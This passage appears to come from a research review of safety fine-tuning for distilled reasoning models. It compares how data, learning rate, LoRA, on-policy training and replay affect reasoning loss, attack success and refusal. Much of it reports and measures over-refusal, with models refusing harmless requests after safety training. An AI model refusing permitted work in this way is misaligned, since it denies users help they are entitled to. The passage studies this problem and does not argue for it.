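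Rewriting helped least with STAR-1, which had also reduced reasoning ability the least. DeepSeek R1 generated both the STAR-1 traces and the traces used to train s1.1-7B to reason, so STAR-1 was probably already close to the model's own style. This fits the idea that unfamiliar text causes the loss.

However, rewriting changes more than the style, because it also replaces the single repeated trace in DirectRefusal with many different versions, which may be longer. An experimenter could isolate the effect of style by having a different model rewrite the same examples and comparing the results. The students trained on rewritten examples still lost between 9 and 16 points, so familiar wording did not prevent all of the loss.

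### Learning rate and the number of updates

Other researchers found little or no loss of reasoning ability. *STAR-1* reports an average loss of 1.1 points across five distilled models, from a 3.0-point loss for R1-7B to a 1.3-point gain for the largest. Yong and Bach reported no loss when they mixed 50 safety examples into distillation, and Zhang, Loye and colleagues also found that accuracy was stable in their six-response study.

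Some of the disagreement probably comes from the learning rate. The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after training on about 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. Each study averages a different set of benchmarks, so only the changes can be compared across studies.

| Study | Safety data | Student | Learning rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.4 | 32.5 |
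| Xie and colleagues | DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.8 | 40.7 |
| *STAR-1* | STAR-1 | R1-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | STAR-1 | R1-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.5 | 54.5 |

Training on the same 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered reasoning scores by 17 points at the highest learning rate and did not lower them at the lowest. The student models and tests also differ, so the table alone does not prove that the learning rate is responsible. But Zhang, Loye and colleagues varied only the rate and also found that high rates harmed reasoning. The 2026 paper *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* cites findings that lower rates also helped models keep their general abilities in ordinary fine-tuning.

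A low learning rate does not always preserve a student's reasoning ability over a long training run. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on SafeChain at the same learning rate as *STAR-1*, and its average accuracy fell from 51.7% to 39.1%. The training took about 1,900 updates (three epochs of 40,000 examples in batches of 64), compared with about 40 in the *STAR-1* runs. Qwen3-8B went through the same training without losing accuracy, so smaller students seem more vulnerable to this loss.

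### Safety examples in the student's own words

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had student models generate their own safety examples from scratch. They gave a frozen copy of the student each harmful request with an added instruction to refuse because the prompt is harmful. The copy answered harmless requests without this instruction. The researchers kept the responses that Llama Guard rated safe and trained the student on them without the instruction.

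The reasoning behind the method starts from a measure of how far a set of training responses lies from what the student would write:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

Here p is the student's own distribution of responses to a request, α is the share of those responses that the safety filter accepts, and p⁺ is the student's distribution with the rejected responses removed. The training responses are all safe and follow the distribution r. The first term is unavoidable when the student switches to safe responses. The second is zero only when the training responses match the student's own safe ones, so a teacher with a different style adds to the distance. The refusal instruction can also add to it, because it changes which safe responses the student writes.

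Across seven Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models, average reasoning accuracy changed by −1.0 to +3.5 points. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, while its rate of harmful responses to the harmful requests in HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Safety improved less in some of the distilled models, and R1-7B still answered 41.9% of StrongReject requests harmfully.

Lee and colleagues also trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, on each other's safety examples. Both lost reasoning accuracy, and the Qwen model lost 22.6 points. Because the examples came from the same requests by the same method, this is better evidence about the effect of unfamiliar text than a comparison between datasets. But the Qwen model was also learning from a weaker reasoner, which could explain part of its loss.

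Training on unfamiliar text does not always harm reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and Qwen3-1.7B's was 7.35 on STAR-1 and 1.55 on the examples it wrote itself. Its accuracy was 64.9% before safety training, 65.0% after training on STAR-1, and 64.4% after training on its own examples.

### Why another model's text can lower ability

The same loss occurs without any safety data. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on reasoning solutions from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the kind of problem it was trained on fell from 46.8% to 41.0%. Training it on its own correct solutions hardly improved its reasoning and still made it forget some general skills, so using a model's own text does not fully prevent forgetting.

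Training on short responses may be especially harmful to reasoning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers without traces lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. Accuracy did not fall when the training signal came instead from a copy of the same model with an example answer in its prompt. The one-sentence traces in DirectRefusal could similarly teach a student to stop reasoning early, even on mathematics.

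A student model that reasons worse after safety training may still have the underlying skill. Qwen models that get worse at mathematics after training on another model's chat answers usually recover most of their accuracy after a little more training on answers they wrote before the chat training. They also do better when the solution starts with text they wrote earlier. The other model's text seems to have pushed them into a style of reasoning that they use badly. If safety training does the same, the drop in reasoning ability occurs partly because the model can't access skills it still has, as happens with safety knowledge when it is suppressed.

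### Updating fewer directions in the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed only how training could alter the student. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method behind QLoRA, which adds the product of two much smaller matrices to each frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its scale. At the lowest possible rank, 1, three of DeepSeek's distilled models became about as safe as they did with full fine-tuning and kept nearly all their reasoning accuracy. Changing the middle layers gave the best results. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over many more directions, with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers of the largest model.

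The researchers explain this with a simplified linear model in which the old and new tasks use separate inputs. When the rank is high enough to learn the new task, the error on the old one is at most roughly:

error on old task ≤ C × (r − rank the new task needs) / d

C is a constant, and d measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. Refusal seems to need few directions while reasoning needs many, so a small update should teach refusal with little damage. The theory also predicts that LoRA works less well when the old ability is simpler. The researchers found this when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to refuse.

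In the same theory, full fine-tuning always destroys the old ability, because training continues until the model fits the new task perfectly. This need not happen in practice, since models fine-tuned on STAR-1 lose almost no reasoning ability. A short run at a low learning rate can teach refusal before it does much damage.

LoRA can also appear to preserve reasoning ability because it trains the student less. When Lee and colleagues used it with their self-written examples, Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score fell by only 1 point. When Fu and colleagues used the same method with full fine-tuning, the score fell by 13 points, from 75.7% to 62.3%. But the LoRA student answered 40.4% of HarmBench requests harmfully, compared with 7.6% for the fully fine-tuned student.

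This explanation does not fit every LoRA result. Xie and colleagues used QLoRA to fine-tune s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal examples. The run was long and made the model much safer, yet its reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%.

### Training on the student's current attempts

Self-written examples become outdated as the student changes during training. On-policy methods avoid this by training on responses that the student has just written. Fu and colleagues have the student respond to a request while a frozen copy of it, which has an extra instruction in its prompt, serves as the teacher. For harmful requests the instruction encourages refusal, and for harmless ones it encourages help. The teacher reads the student's response and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer:

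loss = Σ KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

The sum runs over every token of the student's response. Training actually uses the average of this divergence and its reverse. The researchers tested 30 candidate refusal instructions and picked the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe responses into safe ones.

The teacher's and student's predictions differ most in the first ten tokens of a response, and the difference fades after about 30. Most tokens therefore change the student little. *EOPSA* (2026), a later refinement, finds that about 8% of the tokens account for 80% of the loss. It trains only on tokens that matter for safety, because the differences on the rest are mainly in style, and training on them can damage general ability.

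The table compares the on-policy method with fixed examples from SafeChain and ThinkSafe. All runs use full fine-tuning and requests from the same source. Reasoning accuracy is the average, in percent, over five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

| Student | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
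| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| **Average accuracy** | **68.3** | **63.8** | **64.8** | **67.9** |
| **Average harmful responses** | **54.1** | **41.3** | **17.2** | **12.5** |

On average, the on-policy students lost less than half a point of accuracy and gave the fewest harmful responses. Their 3-point accuracy advantage over ThinkSafe is uneven. It is 8.7 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, but only 0.9 on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH500. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that on-policy training helps preserve accuracy, though it tested a different task. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to write shorter solutions without losing accuracy on MATH500 when it trained on fresh samples of its own work, but it lost substantial accuracy when the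 samples were fixed in advance.

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's current responses, but it scores them instead of giving the student responses to imitate. Jia and colleagues applied it to the STAR-1 requests, with a reward model to score each response and a penalty for drifting too far from the original student. R1-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 55.9%, and the model was slightly safer than it was after fine-tuning on the STAR-1 responses.

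The researchers attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to exploration. They measured how uncertain the model was about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it may change course. On AIME problems, fine-tuning lowered this uncertainty from 3.12 to 2.73, while it was 3.00 after reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuned model's AIME 2024 score did not fall, so there was no loss on that test for the lower uncertainty to explain.

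On-policy training may not be essential for preserving reasoning ability. Lee and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-0.6B, which started with an average accuracy of 45.0%. Reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation both reached 45.7%. Training on a fixed set of examples the model had written itself gave 44.0%, but a version that also kept the model's predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model gave 45.5%. This version took about 3.5 hours, compared with 21 hours for reinforcement learning and 37 for on-policy self-distillation.

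### Missing reasoning examples and limits on answer length

Another possible cause is the lack of reasoning examples in most repair runs. Adding harmless requests seems to help a little. When *STAR-1* added up to 915 harmless examples with reasoning traces, the average accuracy of two students rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. But the missing examples cannot be the main cause of the large losses, because R1-7B lost no accuracy when trained on STAR-1 alone at a low learning rate. Qwen3-0.6B also lost more than 12 points when trained on SafeChain, which consists mostly of harmless requests with long traces.

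Limits on response length can distort the measured loss in reasoning ability. Jia and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens per response, while Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000. A short limit lowers the score of a student that reasons at length, so it can hide part of the loss from safety training, or exaggerate it if training makes responses longer. The short limit is unlikely to explain the damage from DirectRefusal, because its examples are very short and s1.1-7B scored 81.4% on MATH500 under the same limit before safety training.

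Some of the lowest scores probably reflect missing answers as well as wrong ones. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Questions there have up to ten options, and random guessing would score at least about 10%, so many responses must have lacked an answer that the grader could read. The harmful examples in R1-ACT end after the reasoning trace, so the model may have learned to stop there, or it may have run out of tokens. Reading the failed responses would show which happened.

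### Whether safety and reasoning must conflict

Huang and colleagues saw signs of a built-in conflict between reasoning ability and safety, since those of their three reasoning models with higher GPQA scores also gave more harmful responses. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the Qwen3 family shows the opposite. When Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models before any repair, average reasoning accuracy rose from 45.0% in the smallest model to 76.1% in the largest, while the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 68.4% to 35.1%.

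Repairs that take away little reasoning ability are stronger evidence that safety and reasoning need not conflict. STAR-1 made DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model much safer, and its reasoning average rose from 74.8% to 76.1%. A student can therefore learn to refuse most harmful requests in these tests without becoming worse at mathematics or science. The large losses come from particular combinations of data, learning rate and training length, and no single factor explains all of them.

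This also limits what we can infer about distillation from the loss of reasoning ability during safety training. If distillation erased safety, we would expect a large loss, because the student would have to relearn a great deal. But with the same DirectRefusal requests, s1.1-7B's reasoning score fell by 39 points when trained on the original responses, by 9 points with rewritten responses, and not at all with rewritten responses and QLoRA, while its safety score stayed above 96%. All three runs started from the same distilled model, so the differences must come from the repair.

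Small students may still face a trade-off between safety and reasoning. Even with on-policy training, Qwen3-0.6B lost 3.7 points of reasoning accuracy and still gave harmful answers to 15.4% of harmful requests, whereas Qwen3-8B gained 2.5 points and gave harmful answers to only 1.9%.

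## The cost in refused harmless requests

A small amount of safety data could make a student safer by reactivating its old judgment or by teaching it a habit of refusing. Attack success falls in both cases, so only a test for over-refusal, using harmless requests, can distinguish them. A student that has regained its judgment should answer these requests much as the original chat model did, while one that has learned a habit of refusing should turn some away, especially those that sound dangerous.

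Harmless requests are not enough on their own either. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that models that refused few harmless prompts also tended to refuse fewer harmful ones. A simple difference takes both rates into account:

separation = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything. A model with perfect judgment scores 100 points.

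### How the repaired students treated harmless requests

Xie and colleagues gave the safe XSTest prompts to s1.1-7B before and after repair, but did not test the original chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that the chat model answered 93% of these prompts. Their judge counted any answer containing a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, so a more lenient judge might have given a higher figure.

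The table combines these results with the share of safe responses to StrongReject, which stands in for the share of harmful requests refused. The first two columns of numbers are percentages, and separation is in points.

| Student | Safe responses, StrongReject | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before distillation | 94.6 | 93 | 88 |
| s1.1-7B, after distillation | 38.0 | 100.0 | 38 |
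| After 10 DirectRefusal examples | 87.9 | 51.8 | 40 |
| After 1,000 DirectRefusal examples | 99.7 | 49.8 | 50 |
| After 10 STAR-1 examples | 98.1 | 30.2 | 28 |
| After 1,000 STAR-1 examples | 99.7 | 49.2 | 49 |
| After 10 R1-ACT examples | 75.4 | 43.8 | 19 |
| After 959 R1-ACT examples | 98.1 | 81.2 | 79 |

Ten examples made the student refuse far more often, but did not make it much better at choosing what to refuse. Its separation was 38 points before repair and between 19 and 40 afterward, well below the original model's 88. The starting score probably understates what the student could do, since any model that rarely refuses scores low on this measure. These results suggest that ten examples did not restore the student's old judgment.

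The separation scores are rough. Xie and colleagues report only the safe half of XSTest. The unsafe half would have been a closer match than StrongReject, whose requests are more openly harmful. Their scoring may also give half credit for partial refusals, because 30.2% of 250 prompts is 75.5, which is not a whole number. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of almost 50 points between the original model and the students trained on ten examples.

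The R1-ACT results suggest that the mix of examples matters more than their number. The student answered 43.8% of the harmless prompts after training on ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful requests, and 81.2% after training on the full set, which includes 100 harmless requests. The full set is also larger, but the DirectRefusal and STAR-1 sets grew about as much without adding harmless requests, and the students trained on them still answered only about half of the harmless prompts. However, the student trained on the full R1-ACT set was less well calibrated than its separation suggests, because it still answered many BeaverTails requests harmfully.

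Over-refusal also appeared in a second distilled model, R1-7B. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that it refused 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts before repair, 36.4% after training on STAR-1, and 41.2% after SafePATH, which trains a model to start its reasoning with a short safety reminder.

Using the same refusal in every safety example does not always have such a large effect. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on a fixed refusal refused 9.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 76.0% of the harmful ones. The effect of training on refusals evidently depends on the model and the rest of its training.

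### Adding harmless counterexamples

If training only on harmful requests teaches blanket refusal, adding harmless requests with helpful answers should reduce it. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, using two Llama 3 chat models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They had each model answer each of 5,000 jailbreak-style harmful prompts 64 times and kept the prompts that produced harmful answers only some of the time, which left about 2,400 prompts per model.

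They then fine-tuned each model on half of its prompts, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. One version used the half on which the model had failed most often, and another used a random half. In further runs, they kept the same harmful examples in the same order but alternated them with an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, such as long role-play setups. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of adding the harmless prompts. The table gives percentages.

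| Training data | 8B: attack success, WildJailbreak | 8B: jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | 8B: plain harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success, WildJailbreak | 3B: jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | 3B: plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
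| Hardest, plus harmless prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random harmful prompts | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Random, plus harmless prompts | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

The harmless examples cut refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts by 24 to 49 points, while attack success rose by only 2 to 6 points. These refusals remained above their original level. Training on ordinary harmless prompts alone raised them by at most 10 points, so fine-tuning by itself does not explain the much larger increase after harmful-only training.

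Over-refusal after repair shows that the repair did not restore the model's old behavior, but it does not show that distillation erased the knowledge behind that behavior. The erasure explanation does predict over-refusal at small doses, which Xie and colleagues found. But the two Llama models in this experiment also began refusing indiscriminately, though they had not been distilled, could already tell most harmful requests from harmless ones, and trained on safe answers in their own words. Training data that contains only harmful requests never penalizes a wrongful refusal, so a student can fit it without using whatever judgment it has.

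### When refusals spread to other topics

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B to refuse just one kind of request, those for political manipulation and propaganda. The training set had about 40,000 such prompts, nearly all paired with refusals the model had written itself. After four epochs, the model refused 84.75% of new prompts of this kind, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%.

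Those numbers alone do not show that training on one topic activated a general understanding of harm, because refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose from 2% to 74%. Under the suppression explanation, safety should recover even on harms the examples do not cover, but this experiment shows that blanket refusal can produce the same pattern. Broad recovery is therefore evidence for suppression only if the student still answers harmless requests.

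The researchers then tested several kinds of harmless data. In one version of the experiment, adding about 5,000 SafeChain prompts with their original answers brought XSTest refusals down to 15.2%. Using Qwen3-8B's own answers to nearly the same prompts brought the rate down to 5.2%, though unsafe responses became slightly more common. The researchers had filtered refusals out of Qwen3-8B's answers, so part of the improvement may come from the filter rather than the familiar style.

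They also wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. For example, a harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and its harmful counterpart asks for a text condemning the agency's enforcement of that policy as malicious. Adding the harmless prompts from such pairs to the training data cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Correct refusals fell less, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

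R1-7B responded in much the same way. When the researchers added harmless halves to a mixture that already contained SafeChain data, its wrongful refusals on new pairs fell by 53 points and its correct refusals fell by 4. XSTest refusals changed little in both models. The harmless halves seem to have taught the models a particular distinction within politics. If they had restored general judgment, the models' answers on other subjects should have improved too.

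### Varying harmful and harmless examples separately

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the two doses independently. They started with a Llama base model that had been trained to follow instructions but had no safety training. The harmless examples were prompts that a safety classifier flagged but a stronger model judged harmless. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of responses that were unsafe, then the percentage of harmless prompts that were refused.

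| Harmful examples | No harmless examples | 600 harmless examples | 1,200 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 / 13.0 | 1.90 / 3.2 | 1.60 / 1.2 |
| 1,200 | 0.85 / 12.0 | 1.45 / 4.0 | 1.10 / 1.4 |
| 1,400 | 0.80 / 12.2 | 1.15 / 5.0 | 1.10 / 2.0 |

Without harmless examples, increasing the number of harmful examples from 600 to 1,800 made little difference to over-refusal, which stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. Adding 600 harmless examples cut over-refusal by more than half and reduced safety by less than one point.

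These low rates come from test prompts that resemble the training data. After the final training run, on 1,200 examples of each kind, the model refused 34.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. That run's higher learning rate may explain part of the difference, but the difference also suggests that the counterexamples help most with requests similar to them.

Li, Yu and colleagues also compared three training sets, each with 2,400 examples, on a wider range of benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the model trained only on harmful requests gave unsafe responses 2.1% of the time and refused 56.5% of harmless prompts. The rates were 27.4% and 18.1% with only harmless requests, and 4.4% and 27.7% with half of each. Because the sets were the same size, the number of examples cannot explain these differences.

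### Refusal statements and reasons

Over-refusal also depends on how safe responses are worded. Kim and Kim split safe responses into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on general instructions and the same harmful requests, answered with the refusal alone, the rationale alone or both. The responses had no reasoning traces.

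The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that two of the models answered.

| Safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal only | Llama-3.1-8B, rationale only | Llama-3.1-8B, both | Qwen2.5-7B, refusal only | Qwen2.5-7B, rationale only | Qwen2.5-7B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 | 31 | 65 | 37 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 | 28 | 66 | 39 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 | 24 | 55 | 36 |
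| 2,048 | 16 | 70 | 35 | 20 | 54 | 34 |

In all these runs, the models complied with no more than 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a set of plain harmful instructions, so harmful compliance barely changed between 256 and 2,048 examples. Over the same range, the share of harmless prompts answered by the Llama model trained on stock refusals fell from nearly half to about a sixth, while the share answered by the one trained on rationales hardly changed.

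Kim and Kim suggest that stock refusals teach a model to react to individual words. To test this, they trained models on rationales but added a stock refusal whenever the request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the Llama model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When they chose a different word, it still answered 88% to 90% of the "shoot" questions. Only about 51 of the 256 training responses contained the added refusal, so a few dozen examples can be enough to make a model refuse more harmless questions containing a word.

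With 256 examples, the Llama model answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on rationales that named the requested action, and 66% after training on generic ones. However, explaining a refusal does not always prevent over-refusal. STAR-1 traces discuss the particular request at length, yet training on ten of them gave s1.1-7B the lowest XSTest score of any repaired version. Their final answers are still refusals, and ten examples may be too few for a student to learn that the reasons matter.

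### Equal attack success, unequal usefulness

An attack success rate can leave out a lot about a model, as the Llama models trained on 2,048 examples show. The refusal-only version complied with 1% of AdvBench requests and the rationale-only version with 2%. On MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests, both rates were 0%. By these measures, the model trained on stock refusals is only slightly safer.

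Out of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, though, the refusal-only model answered about 40 and the rationale-only model about 175. Using AdvBench for the harmful requests, their separation scores are 15 and 68 points:

refusal only: 99 − 84 = 15

rationale only: 98 − 30 = 68

A model that refused every request would have a lower attack success rate than both, but its separation would be 0. As Gupta and colleagues argue, comparisons of safety training methods have to consider attack success and over-refusal together.

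A dose-response curve that shows only attack success can't show whether safety data restored the model's judgment or made it refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Yong and Bach did not report over-refusal in their mixing experiment, so their student model might now answer nearly every harmless request that sounds dangerous, or almost none. This limits what the experiment can show about why safety was lost.

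## Replay experiments that separate keeping old refusals from teaching new ones

A safety example used during new training can keep a model close to how it already responds to harmful requests, or it can teach the model a response from another source. Most of the experiments so far cannot distinguish these effects because they train on written responses and then count refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated them by using the same replay examples with two different training signals. They studied ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks, not reasoning distillation, but their results affect how to interpret the distillation experiments.

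### The same examples with two training signals

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and ran for three epochs. They used LoRA with a rank of 16 and merged the changes into the model after each task.

The researchers mixed the same 500 replay examples from WildJailbreak into every task. Of these, 350 pair a refusal with a harmful request, and 150 pair a helpful answer with a harmless request that resembles a jailbreak. The researchers kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones it already answered, so the examples did not correct any of its decisions. However, the wording of the responses came from WildJailbreak, not from the model.

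Training reduced this quantity:

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α · MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ)

Here f is the model in training, X and Y are the task prompts and answers, and Xᵣ and Yᵣ are the replay prompts and their supplied responses. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The first term trains the model on the new task, and the second trains it to reproduce the supplied responses, as most of the safety training in earlier sections does.

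The third term keeps the model close to the original model. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran the original model on each supplied response and recorded the score it gave every possible next token at every position. These scores, Zᵣ, determine the model's probabilities. MSE is the mean squared error between Zᵣ and the current model's scores. "Matching" is a clearer name here than the paper's "distillation", because the term involves no reasoning traces and no stronger teacher.

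Setting α and β to 0 or 1 switches each replay term off or on. Suppose the original model gave the first word of a refusal an 80% probability. Training on supplied responses pushes that probability toward 100%, while matching the original model pulls it back to 80% whenever it moves.

### Results for Mistral and Llama

The researchers measured attack success on 240 plain harmful requests from HarmBench. They measured over-refusal on the harmless half of XSTest and 500 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that are especially easy to mistake for harmful ones. The table gives percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

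| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: OR-Bench-Hard refused | Mistral: XSTest refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: OR-Bench-Hard refused | Llama: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Tasks and matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
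| Tasks and both signals | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

The original Mistral model answered more than half of the harmful requests, so keeping its old refusals cannot explain why it answered only 1.0% after training on supplied responses. The model learned to refuse requests it had previously answered, and it also began to refuse two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Matching kept both rates within about 5 percentage points of the original model's.

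Supplied responses made Mistral more cautious, but they also taught it to better separate harmful requests from fairly easy harmless ones. If every answer that was not harmful counts as a refusal, its separation score rose from 43 to 71 points with XSTest as the harmless set. With the harder requests in OR-Bench-Hard, the score barely changed, going from 35 to 33 points, because the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests.

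Llama, by contrast, already refused most harmful requests before fine-tuning, but it also refused 72.4% of the hard harmless prompts. Matching preserved this over-refusal too, while fine-tuning on the tasks alone sharply reduced both kinds of refusal. High over-refusal after safety training may therefore come from the original model, and only a comparison with that model can show whether the training added it.

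The two replay terms partly counteracted each other. Adding the term for matching the supplied responses reduced XSTest refusals in both models, but it raised Mistral's attack success from 1.0% to 7.1%. Splitting Mistral's 500 replay examples equally between harmful and harmless ones reduced its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 and 15 points in two task orders, but raised attack success by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other.

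None of this showed in the task scores, where Mistral's average for code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, up from 9.8 originally. Without replay, the order of the tasks had a large effect on safety. Llama's attack success rate rose to only 10.4% when the model learned science questions first but averaged 47.7% when it learned them last, so the damage from one task depended on the training before it.

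Other studies of supplied refusals have found the same side effect. Pham and colleagues saw over-refusal rise as they added more safety examples, even after the gains in safety had become small. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a small Qwen model became more likely to refuse even ordinary prompts early in training. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that safety responses from an outside teacher made a reasoning model that also handles images much safer but increased its refusals of harmless inputs.

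### Whether refusals still work the same way inside the model

Two models can refuse the same requests for different internal reasons. To look for such differences, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that earlier research linked to refusing:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

They computed the direction from 112 prompts of each kind, at one layer near the middle of each model, and recomputed it after every task. Its cosine similarity to the original direction shows how far it has turned.

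In Mistral, the similarity was 0.976 after matching, 0.718 after training on supplied responses, and 0.737 after training on the tasks alone. The refusal direction therefore turned about equally far in a model that answered 1% of harmful requests and in one that answered 70%. It barely turned in the matched model, which still answered 46.7%. How far the direction turns does not show whether a model is safe or has become less safe.

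The researchers then tested whether refusals depended on this direction by removing it from the activations while the model wrote:

x′ ← x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x is an activation and r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of the activation that points along r̂. They applied it to each fine-tuned model using that model's own direction, with 60 harmful prompts that they had not used to find the direction. The table gives the percentage of refusals that disappeared.

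| Training | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69 | 42 |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 6 | 19 |
| Tasks and matching | 71 | 32 |
| Tasks and both signals | 54 | 30 |

The Llama results are the most informative. Attack success ended up similarly low after training on supplied responses (1.2%) and after matching (4.9%). But removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after matching, about the same share as in the original model, and only 6% after training on supplied responses. With supplied responses, the figure was already down to 3% after the first task. The contrast also held across three random seeds in one task order.

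Supplied responses therefore seem to have taught Llama to refuse without relying on the old signal. But the refusals might depend on a different direction, or on the same kind of signal in another layer, and the test would miss both. The difference was also smaller in Mistral. In a single check on Google's Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction eliminated 59% of refusals after matching and 15% after supplied responses, so the contrast appears in three model families.

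### Replay studies that vary the dose

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500 replay examples from one source, so their results cannot show how much replay a model needs. They also weighted the two replay terms equally, although the terms are on different scales, and another weighting could change the balance between them. Other studies have varied the amount of safety data or the source of the responses.

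Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compared the two signals at very small doses. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, using 1,000 examples of which a tenth were harmful questions with harmful answers. Without protection, the model then gave harmful responses to 51.0% of test requests. Their method removes the part of each task update that directly opposes the safety update. It also trains on safety examples, either by imitating supplied refusals or by matching the original model's probabilities:

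matching loss = KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) on harmful requests

With ten safety examples, harmful responses fell to 31.5% with supplied refusals and 4.6% with matching. Using more examples, up to 200, lowered the matching result only slightly, to between 3.5% and 3.9%. The researchers say supplied refusals needed at least 100 examples to become comparable to matching.

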